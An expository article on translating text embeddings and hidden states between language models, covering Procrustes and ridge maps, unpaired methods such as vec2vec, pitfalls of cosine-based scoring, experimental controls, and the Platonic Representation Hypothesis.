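# Translating embeddings between language models as a test of shared representation geometry

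## What it means to translate embeddings between models

A text embedding is a list of numbers (a vector), usually several hundred long, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network, called an embedding model, gives texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together, so a search engine can find documents that answer a question even when they share no words with it. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A hidden state is a vector inside a language model. While the model processes a text, each layer computes one hidden state for every token (a word or a piece of a word) and passes it to the next layer. Unlike an embedding, which summarizes a whole text, a hidden state is an intermediate result that the rest of the network still has to process.

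Two models often embed the same sentence as vectors with no visible relation to each other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared the raw vectors that different public embedding models give to the same texts. Between GTR, built on T5, and Granite, built on RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity was −0.03, and picking the nearest vector among 8,192 candidates found the matching text no more often than guessing. Models built on the same pretrained network are an exception. GTE and E5 both started from BERT, and their raw vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.68, enough to find the matching text practically every time.

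Two models' vectors for the same text can have a cosine similarity near zero even when their embedding spaces have the same geometry. Two street maps of one town, the second drawn a quarter turn away from the first, show how. The station is at (3, 0) on the first map and (0, 3) on the second, and the church is at (0, 4) on the first and (−4, 0) on the second. They are 5 units apart on both maps, but the cosine similarity between the station's two positions is 0. Embedding spaces can differ in this way because training mostly rewards a model for the relations among its vectors, and rotating the whole space doesn't change those relations. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, traces the incompatibility to differences in architecture or initialisation (the random numbers from which a network starts). A cosine near zero can't show whether two real models differ only by a rotation, because it would look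 much the same if their geometries had nothing in common.

### Translators, with and without pairs

A translator is a learned map that takes vectors from one model's space to another's. If $M_A(d)$ is the vector that model A gives to a text $d$, and $M_B(d)$ the vector that model B gives to it, then a good translator $F$ satisfies

$$F(M_A(d)) \approx M_B(d)$$

for texts that played no part in fitting it.

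In paired translation, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and adjusts $F$ to bring each translated vector as close as possible to the other model's vector for the same text. Dar regards this as easy. In unpaired translation, the researcher has vectors from model A and model B that were made from different texts, so there are no known pairs to match. Jha and colleagues fitted their unpaired translators on two disjoint sets of a million short passages each. They were concerned that someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the space of a known model, where tools for recovering the text already exist.

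Unpaired fitting can use little besides the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. Dar's method compares these shapes directly. It groups each cloud into clusters, tabulates the similarities among the cluster centres within each space, and searches for the matching of centres that makes the two tables agree best. This search works only if the two models place topics at similar relative distances.

### What each class of map preserves

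An orthogonal map is a rotation or a reflection. Its matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, and from this it follows that

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x\cdot y.$$

An orthogonal map preserves every dot product, and therefore every length, distance and angle. It also has an exact inverse, so translating a vector there and back returns it unchanged, even if no text would produce that vector. With paired data, the orthogonal map that minimizes the total squared distance between the translated source vectors and their partners has a closed-form solution, known as the Procrustes fit. If the source vectors are the columns of a matrix $X$, their partners are the columns of $Y$, and the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then the map is $W = UV^\top$.

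A general linear map may also stretch, squash and shear. It keeps straight lines straight and preserves vector arithmetic. If the step from "Paris" to "France" equals the step from "Rome" to "Italy" in one space, the two steps remain equal after translation. But a linear map can change distances, and therefore which points are nearest neighbours. If we add a town hall at (0, 0) to the street map, its nearest neighbour is the station, which is 3 units away, while the church is 4 units away. Doubling every first coordinate puts the station 6 units away, so the church is now nearer. A linear map that squashes a direction flat also destroys information. An affine map is a linear map plus a fixed shift.

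A nonlinear map, in practice a small neural network, is not guaranteed to preserve any of the geometry of the original space. With enough capacity, it can map any finite set of distinct points onto any other, so a good fit on the training pairs alone is no evidence about geometry. Success on new texts is better evidence, but it shows only that the relation between the two spaces is regular enough to learn. Jha and colleagues trained a nonlinear translator with a penalty for changing the dot products among the vectors in a batch, which pushes it towards behaving like a rotation.

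A single linear map only approximates the relation between two word spaces, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of a word space and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were. But more flexible maps can also do worse, depending on the measure. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) translated hidden states between language models that had each learned from only one language. Affine and nonlinear maps came closer to the target vectors than a rotation did, but they were worse at picking out the matching sentence.

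### Geometry, neighbours and the data manifold

"Shared geometry" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement in later work depends on which is meant. Metric geometry is the set of numerical distances and angles among a model's vectors. Two models share it if these values are about the same in both. In Dar's example, the cosine similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" would be about the same in each model. Relational structure is a weaker notion that covers only which items are neighbours or linked. Suppose one model puts a sentence's three nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another puts the same three at 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The two models have the same neighbours in the same order but different metric geometry.

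If an orthogonal map translated one model's embeddings perfectly into another's, this would show that the two sets of embeddings share the same metric geometry, because orthogonal maps preserve distances. A perfect translation by a general linear or nonlinear map would show less, because those maps can change distances.

A model's space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the vectors that ordinary text produces do not spread evenly through it. *MANCE* (2026) assumes that they occupy a structured region of fewer dimensions, shaped by the network and by the data, and models that region as a data manifold, a surface that may curve. Similarly, every town on Earth lies close to a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. A vector is off-manifold if it lies in a region where the model rarely or never places vectors from ordinary text, like a point a thousand kilometres underground.

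Nobody can compute the manifold directly, so researchers use approximations. *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, a 2026 paper on models that process both images and text, collects a bank of hidden states from normal operation and scores a new state by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in that bank. States that score above a threshold count as off-manifold. The threshold is a quantile of the bank's own scores, so a small, chosen share of normal states also counts as off-manifold. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines divergence more narrowly, as lying outside the set of states that inputs of a particular class produce, so a state can be divergent for its class but normal for the model as a whole.

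Off-manifold vectors usually arise when someone edits a hidden state, as in steering, where a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied hidden states that lie along a curve as the mean of a distribution of numbers runs from 300 to 700. Moving a state in a straight line between two parts of the curve cut across the inside of the bend and produced predictions far from the intended family of distributions. Moving it along the curve kept the predictions much closer. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this into a general model in which stronger steering pushes states further off the manifold and the remaining layers decode them less reliably. The link between distance and unreliability is an assumption of that model.

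### From word vectors to text embeddings

Translating between vector spaces predates today's language models. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) worked with word vectors, which a simple network learns for individual words from the words that appear near them. They plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five in two dimensions and found much the same pattern in English and Spanish after rotating one plot by hand. So they took the 5,000 most frequent words in the source language, obtained translations from Google Translate, and fitted a linear map to the pairs. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and chose the target-language word with the nearest vector. With vectors trained on several billion words, the nearest Spanish word was the listed translation for 53% of English test words, and the listed translation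 was among the nearest five for 75%. The 53% figure somewhat understates the method's accuracy because they counted synonyms as errors.

They attributed this success to the similarity of geometric arrangements and described the relation between the spaces as a rotation with scaling, but the map they fitted was not restricted to that form. In their smaller experiments, English to Spanish worked best with 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones. A map from 800 dimensions to 200 cannot be a rotation because it flattens at least 600 directions. The word vectors may have varied little along those directions, but the accuracy score alone cannot show whether they did.

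In 2015, other researchers found that requiring the map to be orthogonal improved word translation. Later methods did without a dictionary of word pairs. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) stated the premise that makes this possible, which is that if meaning lies in the relative distances among word vectors, then spaces learned from similar content should have similar structure whatever the language.

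The best-known demonstration is *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* by Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017). They trained a discriminator, a network that classifies vectors as translated or native, and at the same time adjusted a nearly orthogonal map to make the discriminator fail. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlapped, they collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours and used them as a dictionary for a Procrustes fit. They also corrected the similarity score for hubs, vectors that are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. From English to Italian, the method found a correct translation for 66.2% of test words, against 63.7% for the best method with a real dictionary. From English to Russian, using a dictionary worked better, with 51.7% correct against 44.0%.

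Whole texts are harder to match than words. A language has a limited vocabulary, and most of its words have counterparts in other languages, but two collections of sentences may have no sentences in common. Jha and colleagues presented their system, vec2vec, as the first to translate text embeddings without any paired examples, and Zhou and colleagues have since studied the same question for hidden states.

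### Two inferences from a translation score

Researchers infer shared geometry from good translation. Mikolov and colleagues reasoned this way about languages. Jha and colleagues made a stronger claim about unpaired text embeddings: "Any success at unsupervised translation will come solely from the common geometric structure". They took their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that well-trained models converge on one way of representing the world.

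The other conclusion is that a failed translation implies an off-manifold vector. A translator learns from vectors that ordinary text produced, so it should work in the region where such vectors lie. If it translates a vector badly, that vector probably came from outside that region. Mikolov and colleagues used a related idea in early work on translating English words into Spanish, where they skipped a translation whenever the mapped vector was not close to any Spanish word. With a cosine cut-off of 0.6, they kept 54% of the test words, and the share with a correct translation among the nearest five rose to 90%. They concluded only that a mapped vector far from every Spanish word signals a probable mistranslation, not that the English vector was itself abnormal.

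The two inferences are logically independent, since one is about a pair of models and the other is about a single vector. Suppose model B's space is a nonlinear distortion of model A's, with very different distances, and a nonlinear translator has learned the mapping from paired texts. It translates every vector that text produces and fails only outside that region. Every failure then correctly identifies an off-manifold vector, but the good translation of ordinary vectors wrongly suggests that the models share metric geometry.

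Translation can also fail between spaces that share a geometry. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, applied the unpaired method of Conneau and colleagues from English to English, where the right translation of a word is the word itself. The method matched over 99% of test words when one algorithm had produced both sets of vectors from separate samples of Wikipedia, but none when two different algorithms had produced them, for all ten pairs of algorithms. Rescaling and centring the vectors did not help. Yet a Procrustes fit on 5,000 known pairs matched between 96.7% and 99.9% of the words in the same spaces, so a suitable orthogonal map existed, and every vector belonged to an ordinary English word. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training procedure got stuck in poor local solutions.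 Because the failure came from the search for a translator, it does not weaken the inference from good translation to shared geometry.

If good translation requires shared geometry, then embeddings will translate badly between models that lack it, even when the vectors are ordinary. For those models, we can't infer anything about where a vector lies from a bad translation. A bad translation is therefore evidence that a vector is off-manifold only if the same translator has been shown to work on ordinary vectors from the same model.

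## How translation fidelity is measured

A researcher tests a translator on ordinary vectors by fitting it on some texts and scoring it on others. How to interpret the result depends on how flexible the translator is, which score the researcher picks and what a worthless translator would have scored. In the formulas below, $x_i = M_A(d_i)$ and $y_i = M_B(d_i)$ are the vectors that models A and B give to text $d_i$, and $\hat y_i = F(x_i)$ is the translation.

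### Fitting a translator to pairs

Embeddings are easy to pair because each model gives one vector per text, but hidden states are harder because two models may split the same text into different tokens. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) cut each text where every model's tokenizer has a boundary. They then paired the models' hidden states at the last token before the cut, so that both states depend on the same words.

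The Procrustes fit is the strictest of the common translators. It minimizes

$$\|WX - Y\|_F^2 = \sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2$$

over orthogonal matrices $W$. The closed form from the previous section, $W = UV^\top$ with $YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, follows in a few steps. Because $W$ preserves lengths, the sum equals $\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)$, so the best $W$ is the one that makes the trace largest. The trace equals $\sum_k \sigma_k Z_{kk}$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values and $Z = U^\top W V$ is again orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity.

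Researchers often subtract each space's mean before the fit, and some also allow a single scale factor, which multiplies every distance by the same number and so preserves the order of neighbours. Spaces of different dimension need more preparation. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared networks that embed images of tissue slides, and reduced every space to the same number of dimensions before the Procrustes fit. It used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the rest.

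Ridge regression drops the requirement that the map be orthogonal. It finds the matrix $L$ that minimizes

$$\|LX - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\|L\|_F^2, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad L = YX^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the map most along directions in which the source vectors vary little, where the data constrain the map least. Without the penalty, a linear map between 768-dimensional spaces can send any 768 linearly independent source vectors exactly to any 768 target vectors, even those of the wrong texts.

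A small neural network can also learn nonlinear maps. Kim and colleagues translated between the hidden states of five language models. They gave each model a linear encoder into a shared space and a linear decoder out of it, and all the models shared two small nonlinear networks. To translate from one model to another, they applied the first model's encoder and the second model's decoder. This required five encoder–decoder pairs, whereas a separate translator for each direction between every two models would have required 20. Training reduced the squared error of the translations, plus a contrastive term that pulled the shared-space vectors of the same text together and pushed those of different texts apart. The contrastive term trained the translator to distinguish texts, which retrieval scores also measure.

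Relative representations need almost no fitting. Dar credits them to Moschella and colleagues (2022). A researcher picks anchor texts $a_1, \dots, a_k$, embeds them with both models, and describes any other text by its similarities to the anchors:

$$r_A(d) = \big[\cos(M_A(d), M_A(a_1)), \dots, \cos(M_A(d), M_A(a_k))\big].$$

The two models' descriptions $r_A(d)$ and $r_B(d)$ have the same length, and each position means the same thing in both, so they are directly comparable even if the models' own vectors have different dimensions. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, points out that rotating or rescaling a space does not change its angles. If the two spaces differ only in those ways, the descriptions agree exactly.

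This gives a description common to both models. Translating it into a vector in model B's space requires finding a vector whose cosine similarities to B's anchors match the description. With enough anchors, least squares can find this vector, and the whole procedure is then a linear map from A's normalized vectors to B's, with the anchors as training pairs. The original vector's length is lost because cosine similarity doesn't depend on it.

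### The scores

Mean cosine similarity is the simplest score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat y_i \cdot y_i}{\|\hat y_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

(The formula that Jha and colleagues print is for one minus the cosine, but their tables give the similarity itself.)

Retrieval scores ask instead whether the translation picks out the right text from a pool of $N$ candidates. Let $r_i$ be 1 plus the number of candidates that lie closer to $\hat y_i$ than $y_i$ does. Then

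$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i = 1], \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

Many papers call top-1 accuracy Recall@1. Recall@10 is the share of translations with the right candidate among the nearest ten. Random guessing from a pool of $N$ candidates gives a top-1 accuracy of $1/N$ and a mean rank of $(N+1)/2$, so both numbers are hard to interpret without the pool size.

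A few very poor translations can dominate the mean rank. When Jha and colleagues translated GTE embeddings into the space of E5, top-1 accuracy was 0.99 but the mean rank was 5.19. If 99% of the translations had rank 1, the other 1% must have had an average rank of about 420.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation among the target vectors a translation reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\hat y_i - y_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i - \bar y\|^2},$$

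where $\bar y$ is the mean target vector. A perfect translation scores 1, and a translator that always outputs $\bar y$ scores 0. Worse translators score below 0. Unlike cosine and retrieval by cosine, $R^2$ penalizes errors of length. It also depends on the coordinates. In raw coordinates, a few directions with large variance can decide the result. Kim and colleagues compute it after whitening, which gives all directions roughly equal variance, so that errors in minor directions count about as much as errors in major ones.

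Round-trip error needs a second translator $G$ that goes from B back to A:

$$\frac{\sum_i \|G(F(x_i)) - x_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2}.$$

Round-trip error can be computed without any vectors from model B, so researchers without paired embeddings can use this measure. But a wrong rotation followed by its inverse also gives an error of 0, so a small round-trip error is weak evidence that the translation was right.

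These measures often give conflicting results for the same translator. For OLMo, one of the models that Kim and colleagues studied, top-1 retrieval accuracy among 3,600 candidates was at least 99.8% in every direction. Yet passing OLMo's hidden states into the shared space and back preserved only 77% of their variance, against about 99% for the other four models. Retrieving one text from a few thousand evidently doesn't require the whole vector. Kim and colleagues suspect that the variance was lost because the shared space has 3,072 dimensions, while OLMo's states have 4,096.

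Chanda and Madiraju tried five ways to bring tissue encoders into a shared space. Procrustes best preserved each encoder's own neighbourhoods and allowed the most accurate reconstruction, with an $R^2$ of 0.588, but its Recall@1 among 5,000 candidates was only 0.604. A method that fits a separate linear projection for each encoder to make the projected vectors agree reached 0.997. Ranking the methods by retrieval alone would therefore give the wrong order for preserving geometry.

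### A four-point example

Four points are enough to show how high scores can coexist with different geometry. Suppose models A and C give four texts these vectors:

| Text | Space A | Space C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

For the Procrustes fit, $YX^\top$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 4. Its singular value decomposition has $U = V = I$, so the best orthogonal map is the identity. Each translated vector points in the same direction as its target, so the mean cosine is 1. The nearest candidate is also the right one for all four texts, so the translation gets the highest possible score on both measures.

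The distances between texts, however, differ between the two spaces. In space A, text 2 is 2 units from text 4 and about 2.24 units from texts 1 and 3, so its nearest neighbour is text 4. In space C, text 4 is the farthest of the three at 4 units, while texts 1 and 3 are about 2.83 units away. The mismatch does lower the explained variance. The squared errors add up to 2 and the total variation of the targets is 16, so $R^2$ is 0.875. Allowing an overall scale factor raises it only to 0.9, at a factor of 1.2, because texts 1 and 3 need a factor of 1 and texts 2 and 4 need a factor of 2.

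A general linear map removes the remaining error. Doubling every second coordinate sends space A exactly onto space C, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$ finds this map. $R^2$ is now 1, but only because the map changes the distances that differed between the two spaces. The gap between the rotation's score and the linear map's score shows that the two spaces have different metric geometry.

Relative representations do not capture the difference at all. With texts 1 and 2 as anchors, text 4 has the description (0, −1) in both spaces, because all the angles agree and only the lengths differ. This hardly matters for embedding models that scale every vector to length 1, since the angles between unit vectors determine the distances between them. It can matter a good deal for hidden states, which vary in length.

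Suppose now that the researcher has the same eight vectors but doesn't know which belong together. The four points in C form a square, which has eight symmetries (four reflections and four rotations, counting the one that moves nothing). Each gives an orthogonal map from A to C with the same squared error of 2, and each matches all four points of A with different points of C. One of these matchings is right, two others get two texts right, and the remaining five get none right. All eight have a round-trip error of 0. A researcher who learned one true pair, say that (0, 1) belongs with (0, 2), could rule out all but two of the matchings, and a second true pair, for text 1 or text 3, would identify the right one. Real embeddings are much less regular than a square, but an unpaired method still relies on them being irregular enough to leave only one good matching.

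### Why cosine alone misleads

In the four-point example, cosine overlooked a difference of length. With real embeddings it can also fail at the more basic task of telling a working translator from a useless one. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec, which they had trained without pairs, with a baseline from optimal transport. That baseline looks for the assignment of source vectors to target vectors with the lowest total cost. It had an easier task, because it could see the candidate targets in advance. For translation from GTR to E5 with 8,192 candidates, the scores were:

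| Method | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity map | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4,082.84 |
| Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 3,888.01 |
| vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |

Mean cosine similarity is the same for vec2vec and optimal transport, but top-1 accuracy, the share of cases where the method finds the right text, is 84% for vec2vec and close to zero for optimal transport.

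This seems to be because the cosine reflects what E5's vectors have in common more than whether the texts were matched correctly. In the rest of the same table, optimal transport scored a cosine of 0.83 or 0.84 when translating into E5 from each of the four other text models tested, although it matched every text correctly from GTE and Stella and essentially none from GTR and Granite.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Scale every target vector to length 1 and let $\mu$ be the mean of the scaled vectors $v_i$. A translator that ignores its input and always outputs $\mu$ has a mean cosine of

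$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu \cdot v_i}{\|\mu\|} = \frac{\mu\cdot\mu}{\|\mu\|} = \|\mu\|.$$

A translator that ignores its input can score an average cosine of at most $\|\mu\|$, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. But embeddings tend to crowd around a common direction. Dar estimates that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's norm, so a translator that always outputs the mean would score something like 0.3 to 0.7. For E5 the figure is probably higher still, because the transport baseline reached 0.83 with almost random matches. Every cosine score therefore needs to be compared with the score from predicting the target mean. $R^2$ already includes this comparison, because predicting the mean gives an $R^2$ of 0.

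Subtracting the mean embedding before scoring removes the similarity that comes only from the mean. With this correction, Dar's linear translator from GTR to E5 had an average cosine of only 0.49, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.98 and its mean rank was 1.06, also with 8,192 candidates. Comparing cosines across the two papers would therefore favor vec2vec, even though it is worse at retrieval. Dar adds that vec2vec has another advantage in cosine because it can reshape the geometry during translation, while his own map keeps it nearly fixed.

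Cosine can also stay high when a translator fails on new material. Jha and colleagues trained a GTR-to-E5 translator on Wikipedia text and search queries, then applied it to medical records. The mean cosine fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, but top-1 accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.01.

### Controls

The identity map leaves every vector unchanged, so its score measures how well the vectors from two models match before translation. For GTE and E5, whose raw vectors are compatible, translation raised the mean cosine from 0.68 to 0.87 but worsened the mean rank from 1.00 to 5.19, so retrieval worked better without it. The identity map requires both spaces to have the same dimension, so Jha and colleagues could not use this control for CLIP, an image and text model with 512 dimensions instead of 768.

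A shuffled control repeats the whole procedure, including the fit, with the pairs scrambled. Any remaining score comes from chance or from properties that all the target vectors share. The control is most useful on held-out texts, because a flexible enough translator can fit even shuffled training pairs perfectly. The held-out texts also must not overlap with the training texts. Kim and colleagues divided their data by document, because two passages from one document overlap so much that seeing the first in training would help with the second.

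Testing on held-out texts guards against overfitting to the training texts, but not against selecting models that happen to translate well. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge map from each model they considered to a reference space and kept only the models with a top-1 accuracy above 50% among 4,096 candidates. The models they kept all scored at least 90%, and the rest scored at most 5%. They state that they study only compatible models. Their near-perfect retrieval results therefore describe models that had already passed a translation test, and do not show how common such models are.

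A self round trip provides a ceiling. If translation passes through a shared latent space, some loss may come from squeezing vectors into that space and would occur even if both models were the same. Chanda and Madiraju estimated this loss by sending each vector into their 64-dimensional shared space and back out to its own encoder's space:

| Score | Into another encoder's space | Self round trip | Share of ceiling |
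|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.470 | 0.807 | 58% |
| $R^2$ | 0.393 | 0.563 | 70% |
| Mean cosine | 0.702 | 0.784 | 90% |

The raw Recall@1 of 0.470 should be judged against 0.81 rather than 1, because even an untranslated vector would be correctly retrieved within its own encoder only 81% of the time. The shares in the last column depend heavily on which score is used, and cosine again gives the highest. These averages also hide differences between directions of translation. Translating into the tissue encoder Virchow was consistently easier than translating into H-optimus-0, another tissue encoder. Symmetric measures that compare two spaces without a translator, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), can't detect such differences.

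The self round trip is only loosely a ceiling on translation, because a decoder could in principle do better with another model's input than with its own model's, particularly if training favoured translation. *NinaXander* (2026), which joins language models of two different architectures, Pythia and RWKV, through a shared latent space, found that translation did not beat self-reconstruction in any of 32 layers, but it describes this as an observation, not a theorem. A low self-reconstruction score also does not always mean that the shared space is too small. In *NinaXander*, the latent space was as wide as the hidden states, yet Pythia's self-reconstruction reached an $R^2$ of only 0.711, for reasons that remain unresolved.

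### Several controls in one study

Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *DuoJEPA*, report several of these controls side by side, though for pairs of different media and not for pairs of language models. One system embeds chest radiographs and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. The other embeds optical and radar satellite images of the same places. In each system they trained two encoders together with a translator in each direction, a single network layer, and no part of the training objective compared the two encoders' own spaces directly. Afterwards they fitted simpler maps between those spaces and tested everything on held-out pairs. The scores are the percentage of queries with the right partner among the nearest ten candidates, out of 202 for the medical data and 4,000 for the satellite data:

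| Map | Radiograph to report / report to radiograph | Optical to radar / radar to optical |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.95 | 0.25 |
| Identity map | 3.5 / 4.0 | 0.45 / 0.25 |
| Rotation from shuffled pairs | 3.0 / 4.0 | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| Rotation with scaling | 77.2 / 79.7 | 82.8 / 83.8 |
| Ridge regression | 74.8 / 77.7 | 83.0 / 85.5 |
| Trained translator | 78.7 / 78.7 | 77.3 / 79.2 |

The identity map and the shuffled rotation both perform at chance, so neither a common coordinate system nor the fitting procedure explains the success of the other maps. Ridge regression performs little or no better than the rotation, which suggests that most of the linear relation between the two spaces is a change of orientation and scale. On the satellite images, the fitted rotation scores 4 to 6 points higher than the trained translator. Gokmen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that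 the translator's contrastive training objective required only enough accuracy to separate the images in a batch.

A rotation fitted to the trained translator's outputs explained 89% to 97% of their variance, and a linear map fitted with ridge regression explained 97% to 99%. The translator is therefore nearly linear, but a small part of what it does is not a rotation.

Comparison with the identity map, which leaves vectors untranslated, showed how much the translator contributed under different designs. One version had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In shorter training runs on the satellite images, this version found the right partner 64.5% and 65.0% of the time in the two directions, close to the standard version's 65.8% and 66.8%. But with the residual connection, the untranslated vectors did just as well, at 64.7%, because the encoders had moved into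 the same coordinates, leaving almost nothing to translate. In the standard version, the untranslated vectors scored 0.23%.

For the satellite images, they also tested translation on a practical task. They fed translated optical embeddings to a land-cover classifier that worked on radar embeddings. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it ranks correct labels above wrong ones, was 75.55, compared with 18.65 for untranslated optical embeddings (the floor) and 76.68 for real radar embeddings (the ceiling). Translation therefore closed 98% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In the other direction it closed 75%, possibly because radar images contain less of the information that the optical classifier uses.

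The most important control for shared geometry is a pair of satellite encoders trained separately, without any translator. A rotation between their two spaces found the right partner only 7.1% and 11.4% of the time, against 70.4% and 69.5% for encoders trained jointly for the same number of steps. The lower figures are still far above the 0.25% expected from random guessing, so the separately trained spaces do have something in common. Ridge regression between them did better than rotation, at 31.7% and 27.8%, which suggests that the relation stretches some directions more than others and so does not preserve distances. The comparison rests on a single training run that also differed in one other setting. Even so, it suggests that joint training produced most of the rotational alignment in the main results, and that the high scores there are not evidence that independently trained encoders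 share a metric geometry.

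## The view that language models share one geometry

Developers normally train language models separately, without aligning one model's vectors with another's. If the resulting spaces still have the same geometry, the cause must be the data, the training task or the networks themselves. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that all three make models' representations more alike.

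### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are converging on one statistical model of reality. It is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence about the same scene are like two shadows of one event. On this view, a network that models either images or text well enough ends up representing the events behind them.

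Huh and colleagues describe a model by its kernel, the table of dot products between its vectors for a set of items. Two models with the same kernel have the same metric geometry. Their experiments use a looser measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. This is the share of an item's nearest neighbours (ten, in the tests described here) that are the same in both spaces, averaged over all items. The score depends only on which items are neighbours, so a high value would show that two models share relational structure, but not that they share distances.

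"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak models did. The paper then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia captions embedded by the language model and the matching images embedded by the vision model. It scored each pair of models by how many nearest neighbours a caption and its image shared, on average. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models.

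The best match scored only 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 on this benchmark's 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain. Part of the gap probably arises because captions leave out details of the image, since more detailed captions gave better alignment. Two language models that read the same text don't have this problem, so they could agree with each other much better than either agrees with a vision model. The main experiments did not compare language models with each other.

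Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why separately trained models might converge. The first is the number of tasks. Each task a model must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must solve many, and predicting text from the whole internet involves many tasks. The second is size, because if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. The third is that training tends to find simple fits, even though large networks can also fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size. They don't expect these reasons to apply to narrow systems, which may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also acknowledge that some of the convergence may come from developers, who often want AI that resembles human thinking.

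Huh and colleagues published this as a position paper, and others have disputed both the measurements and the interpretation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-tests the convergence with calibrated scores. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. A translator needs only the alignment, so it would work just as well if two models agreed because they had picked up the same biases from the internet.

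### The strong version

Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make it possible to find mappings between domains without paired data. Jha and colleagues turned this into a conjecture about text models, the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It states that networks with the same objective and modality but different data and architectures converge to a universal latent space. It also states that a researcher can learn to translate between these networks without knowing which vectors come from the same text.

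The strong version of the hypothesis covers fewer models than the original, because it leaves out translation between images and text, but it is a stronger claim about the models it covers. Two spaces could be similar without anyone being able to find the map between them, as happened with the English word vectors that Hartmann and colleagues studied. Under the strong version, the map can be found from the two sets of vectors alone, and vec2vec is the attempt to find it.

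### How vec2vec translates without pairs

vec2vec sends every vector through a shared latent space. Each model has an input adapter, a small network that takes its vectors into the latent space, and an output adapter that takes latent vectors back out. A single backbone network $T$, which both models share, sits between them. If $E_A$ and $D_A$ are the input and output adapters of model A, and $E_B$ and $D_B$ those of model B, then the translator from A to B and the self round trip of A are

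$$F_{A\to B} = D_B \circ T \circ E_A, \qquad R_A = D_A \circ T \circ E_A.$$

Jha and colleagues train without paired embeddings, so they cannot measure how far a translation is from the right answer. They instead combine several losses, each of which rules out some wrong translators.

Adversarial losses act at two levels. At the output, each embedding space has a discriminator like the one Conneau and colleagues used for word vectors. Training against it rules out translators whose outputs don't look like the target model's vectors, including one that always outputs the mean. But the discriminator compares overall distributions of vectors, so a translator could still give every text a realistic vector that belongs to some other text.

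The other discriminators work in the latent space, where training makes the two models' vectors hard to tell apart. Without these discriminators, each model's vectors could occupy a separate region, and B's output adapter might then fail to decode latents from A even if it decoded those from B well.

The reconstruction loss is the squared error of the self round trip, $\mathbb{E}\,\|R_A(x) - x\|^2$, plus the same term for B. It penalizes latent vectors that lose information about the original embedding.

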